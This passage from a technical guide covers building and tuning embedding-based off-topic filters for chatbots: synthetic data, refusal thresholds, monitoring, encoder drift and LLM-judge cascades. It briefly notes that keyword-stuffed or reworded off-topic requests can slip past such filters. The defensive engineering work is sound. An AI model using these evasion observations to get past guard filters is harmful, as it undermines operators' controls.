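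A trained classifier is at greater risk if only one class is synthetic. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built an off-topic filter for a bank's cash-management chatbot. They trained it on 250 real on-topic queries and 250 synthetic off-topic ones, and tested it on 200 real queries, 46 of which were off-topic. A classifier could separate the two training classes by recognising synthetic text, and would then accept off-topic queries from real users.

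A second LLM helped make the synthetic queries harder to tell from real ones. It received one real and one synthetic query, guessed which was which and gave its reasons. An optimiser then rewrote the generating LLM's instructions to remove the clues, and the cycle repeated. The next table compares the results. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for on-topic and off-topic queries, and the first row is calculated from the make-up of the test set.

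| Filter | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.44 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 (1B), untrained | 0.44 | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | 0.45 | 72% |
| Gemma 3, trained on queries generated in one pass | 0.45 | 73% |
| Classifier on Nomic embeddings | 0.54 | 73% |
| Gemma 3, trained on refined queries | 0.66 | 76% |

Training Gemma on the one-pass queries barely helped, while training it on the refined ones helped a good deal. No filter was more accurate than accepting every query, but one that catches some off-topic queries may be worth a few extra errors.

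A simpler precaution is to have the same model write both classes, so that a classifier can't use the model's style to tell them apart. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes this approach for harmful requests. Each of 74 open-source LLMs wrote pairs of texts, one risky and one harmless, with the same surface features. *Backprompting* (2025) has the related aim of generating realistic, production-like data for a health-advice filter.

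### Choosing questions to refuse

The most useful examples of questions to refuse are those close to the allowed subject. Most SQuAD questions in the wine test were easy to tell from questions about wine. The mistakes came from overlaps between wine and geography, climate, history and prices. For example, "Does price of a wine really matter?" was in the same group of embeddings as an off-topic question about a fine for price sharing.

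For export control, an operator can take an allowed question and change the part that makes it relevant:

| Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|
| Which lasers need an export licence? | Which lasers remove tattoos? |
| Can I take my drone to Korea? | Can I fly my drone over a park? |
| What is the fine for exporting without a licence? | What is the fine for driving without a licence? |

These pairs stop the classifier from treating "laser" or "licence" as proof that a question is on topic. The refused set still needs questions on many unrelated subjects, and perhaps some stuffed ones.

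Questions near the boundary are harder to label. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset now known as CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant with 150 supported purposes. Classifiers handled supported requests well but struggled to recognise unsupported ones. Some of the labels are doubtful. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) points out that "give me the weather forecast for today" is labelled unsupported, even though weather is one of the 150 purposes. A classifier trained on such a label would learn to refuse a legitimate request. Two people should therefore label the close cases separately and agree on a written rule where their labels differ.

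### Setting a threshold from a limit on false refusals

An operator who wants to refuse at most 5% of legitimate questions can choose the threshold in four steps:

1. Score n legitimate questions that played no part in building the filter.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Find the largest whole number k for which k/(n + 1) is at most 0.05, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.
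4. Measure the refusal rate at that threshold on separate off-topic queries.

The third step works because a new legitimate question's score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 gaps between and around the sorted scores. Since k of those gaps lie below the threshold, the chance of scoring below it is k/(n + 1). With 59 questions, k is 3, and with fewer than 19, no value of k meets the limit.

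The 5% false refusal rate is an average over possible samples. With 59 questions, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 12%. With 399 questions, the range narrows to about 3% to 7%. Setting the threshold therefore often takes more on-topic data than computing the centroid.

The questions must be separate from the examples because an example scores too high against a mean that includes it. If the average similarity between questions is 0.6, each of 10 examples scores about 0.80 against their centroid, while a new question scores 0.75. With 86 examples, the gap shrinks to 0.006. In an exemplar filter, the gap stays large because each example matches itself.

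The same threshold can fail in opposite ways with different encoders. For the wine assistant, Maksymenko and colleagues wrote 20 examples for each of the three allowed routes (general questions, product recommendations and small talk) and set the threshold to 0.6 for all four encoders. The F1 score for off-topic messages ranged from 0.927 with one of Google's multilingual encoders to 0.000 with multilingual-e5-base, where the second filter correctly rejected none of them. The router retrieved the five closest examples and added up the similarities within each route. If all five had a similarity of 0.3, at least two would belong to the same route, and that route would reach 0.6. An encoder whose similarities rarely fall below 0.7 would almost never reject a message.

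Limiting false refusals also doesn't guarantee that a filter will catch most of the requests it should refuse. API7 set thresholds for its deny lists so that the filter refused at most 2 of 40 ordinary requests. With text-embedding-3-large, the filter then caught all 15 close paraphrases of the listed phrases but only 6 of 15 requests that pursued the same goal in unrelated words.

### How many refusals will be mistakes?

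Suppose 50 of 1,000 queries are off-topic, and the filter refuses 90% of off-topic queries and 5% of legitimate ones. It correctly refuses 45 queries and wrongly refuses about 48, so slightly more than half of its refusals are mistakes.

If π is the share of off-topic queries, r the refusal rate and f the rate of false refusals, the share of refusals that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

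For nine in ten refusals to be correct here, f would have to fall to about 0.5%, or 5 of the 950 legitimate queries. The procedure above needs at least 199 legitimate questions to set a limit that strict. The stricter limit would also lower the threshold, so the filter would probably refuse fewer than 90% of off-topic queries.

### Monitoring before blocking

API7 recommends running a filter on live traffic for a while in monitor mode, in which the gateway forwards every request and records its score. It also advises operators to look at all the scores, not only those of requests the filter would have blocked. If the threshold is slightly too lenient, the list of those requests stays empty, just as it would if the filter weren't running.

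People then have to label some of the recorded queries. Checking only the would-be refusals reveals false refusals but no misses. In the example above, about 907 of the 1,000 queries pass and 5 of those are off-topic, so a random sample of the passing queries would contain, on average, one miss per 180 or so. Labelling more of the queries that scored just above the threshold finds misses faster, but the operator also needs a random sample to estimate how many there are.

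The operator also has to decide what happens to requests when the encoder is unavailable. API7's product rejects them by default in blocking mode. For a topic filter, it may be better to forward them unchecked, because a few off-topic answers usually do less harm than an outage of the whole helpdesk.

### Changing the encoder

A new encoder makes the old centroid, classifier weights and threshold useless, even if it represents meaning just as well. Suppose a new version of the toy encoder swaps the positions for export control and cooking. Similarities between texts stay the same, but "Which lasers need a licence?" is now at (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), and its score against the old centroid falls from 0.990 to 0.424. The longer egg question moves to (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and scores 0.990. The filter would refuse the laser question and accept the egg question.

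To repair this, the operator embeds the stored examples again, recomputes the centroid or retrains the classifier, and chooses a new threshold on the validation questions. The labels are still valid, so this takes little work if the operator has kept the original texts. At 35 milliseconds each, embedding 172 examples takes about six seconds. A hosted encoder could also change without notice. The operator can detect this by embedding a few fixed sentences every day and comparing the results with their stored embeddings.

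Sahoo, Jain and colleagues report in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026) that even tiny changes to embeddings can ruin a classifier. They trained logistic regression to detect toxic comments from embeddings, then added random noise to the test embeddings and scaled them back to length 1. ROC-AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier had confidence above 0.8 in 72% of its errors, so an operator monitoring only confidence could have missed the failure.

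The noise was much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues equate a noise level of 0.02 with a turn of about 1°. But they added Gaussian noise of that size to each of 896 coordinates, which gives a noise vector with a length of about

$$0.02\sqrt{896} \approx 0.60.$$

Adding this at nearly a right angle to a vector of length 1 turns that vector by about 31°. The drift was also simulated, and real model updates may behave differently, according to the paper's appendix.

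In another test, they added the same vector to every embedding and again report that the ROC-AUC collapsed to about chance. This is hard to explain, because the change should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave their ranking, and so the ROC-AUC, almost unchanged. Something other than drift may have contributed, so the experiment is poor evidence of how much a real update would hurt performance. The swapped positions still show that their advice to retrain and to test on labelled data after every update is sound.

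### Follow-up questions and long conversations

A follow-up such as "And the second one?" has no topic of its own. In the toy example it scored 0.707, and the centroid filter rejected it. The wine test doesn't cover this problem, because it treats every message as the first in a conversation.

One remedy is to embed each message together with the previous accepted one. If the pair's embedding is the average of the two messages' embeddings, "Which lasers need a licence?" followed by "And the second one?" scores 0.949 and passes. But the same question followed by "Could you tell me what ADHD is?" scores 0.904 and also passes. Adding context to every message therefore lets users change the subject after one legitimate question.

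The filter can instead score each message alone and add context only when the result is unclear. With a lower threshold of 0.6, it would refuse the ADHD question, which scores 0.566 alone. The follow-up scores between 0.6 and 0.778, so the filter would score it again with the laser question and accept it. Real follow-ups won't separate this neatly from off-topic questions, so the operator should choose both thresholds using whole conversations. Alternatively, an LLM can rewrite the follow-up as a complete question, but this requires an extra call.

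In long conversations, the filter should add only the last relevant message or two to the new message, because a full transcript would dilute the embedding and could exceed the model's maximum input length. It should also leave out messages it has refused. When Maksymenko and colleagues gave chat history to an LLM router, they replaced earlier off-topic messages with a short placeholder. They also gave small talk its own route, which lets an assistant answer "thanks" without treating it as a question about wine.

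### Speed, and when to ask an LLM

Most of a filter's running time goes into the embedding, so a centroid filter is hardly faster than a simple classifier with the same encoder. In Reflex-Guard, Ahmed and colleagues measured these times per prompt on a GPU:

| Component | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Encoder, with 33 million parameters | 35.27 |
| LightGBM, a form of boosted trees | 2.32 |
| Logistic regression | 2.70 |
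| AdaBoost | 70.93 |
| Random forest | 131.67 |

Replacing logistic regression with a centroid would save at most 2.7 of 38 milliseconds. Most of those 2.7 are probably software overhead, since the calculation is only 384 multiplications and a sum. End to end, including delays that users experience but the component times leave out, the version with logistic regression took 53 milliseconds on average, and the slowest 1% of requests took about 326 milliseconds or more. The paper compares its filter with Llama Guard 2, an LLM-based safety classifier, at 255 milliseconds, but that figure comes from earlier work on different hardware.

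In the wine test, embedding routers and LLM judges were timed on the same messages. The median time was 13 to 225 milliseconds for the embedding routers and 455 to 1,294 milliseconds for the LLMs, all from 2024 or earlier. Running GPT-4o mini on the whole dataset cost $0.34, compared with about $0.02 for hosted embeddings. The LLMs were more accurate, with GPT-4o mini at 90.5% and the best embedding router at 85.6%. But on a sample of 80 messages, GPT-4o mini's accuracy varied from 51% to 94% depending on the order of the routes in the prompt, so an LLM judge needs testing too.

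A cascade uses the embedding filter for clear cases and an LLM judge for the rest. The filter refuses queries that score below a lower threshold, forwards those above an upper one, and sends those in between to the judge. Ahmed and colleagues recommend having either an LLM or a person decide when a score is near the threshold.

In the simplest version, the judge reviews everything the filter would refuse. Suppose the judge catches 99% of off-topic queries and wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate ones, about as GPT-4o mini did in the test by Chua and colleagues. If its mistakes are independent of the filter's, 1,000 queries with 50 off-topic ones give these approximate results:

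| | Rightly refused | Wrongly refused | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 45 | 48 | 0 |
| Judge alone | 50 | 48 | 1,000 |
| Judge reviews the filter's refusals | 45 | 2 | 93 |

The cascade refuses far fewer legitimate queries than either method alone, because it refuses one only when both methods wrongly reject it. In practice the two methods will often make mistakes on the same queries, so the number of wrong refusals would probably be higher than 2. At 38 milliseconds for the filter and 645 for the judge, the average delay would be about 98 milliseconds, and users whose queries the filter accepts would wait only 38.

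The judge can't correct misses it never receives. Raising the upper threshold sends it more of them, but also many more legitimate queries. An off-topic query stuffed with export-control terms may score higher than most legitimate queries, so no practical upper threshold would send it to the judge. The operator can find such queries by also sending the judge a small random sample of accepted traffic, which it can review later without delaying users.
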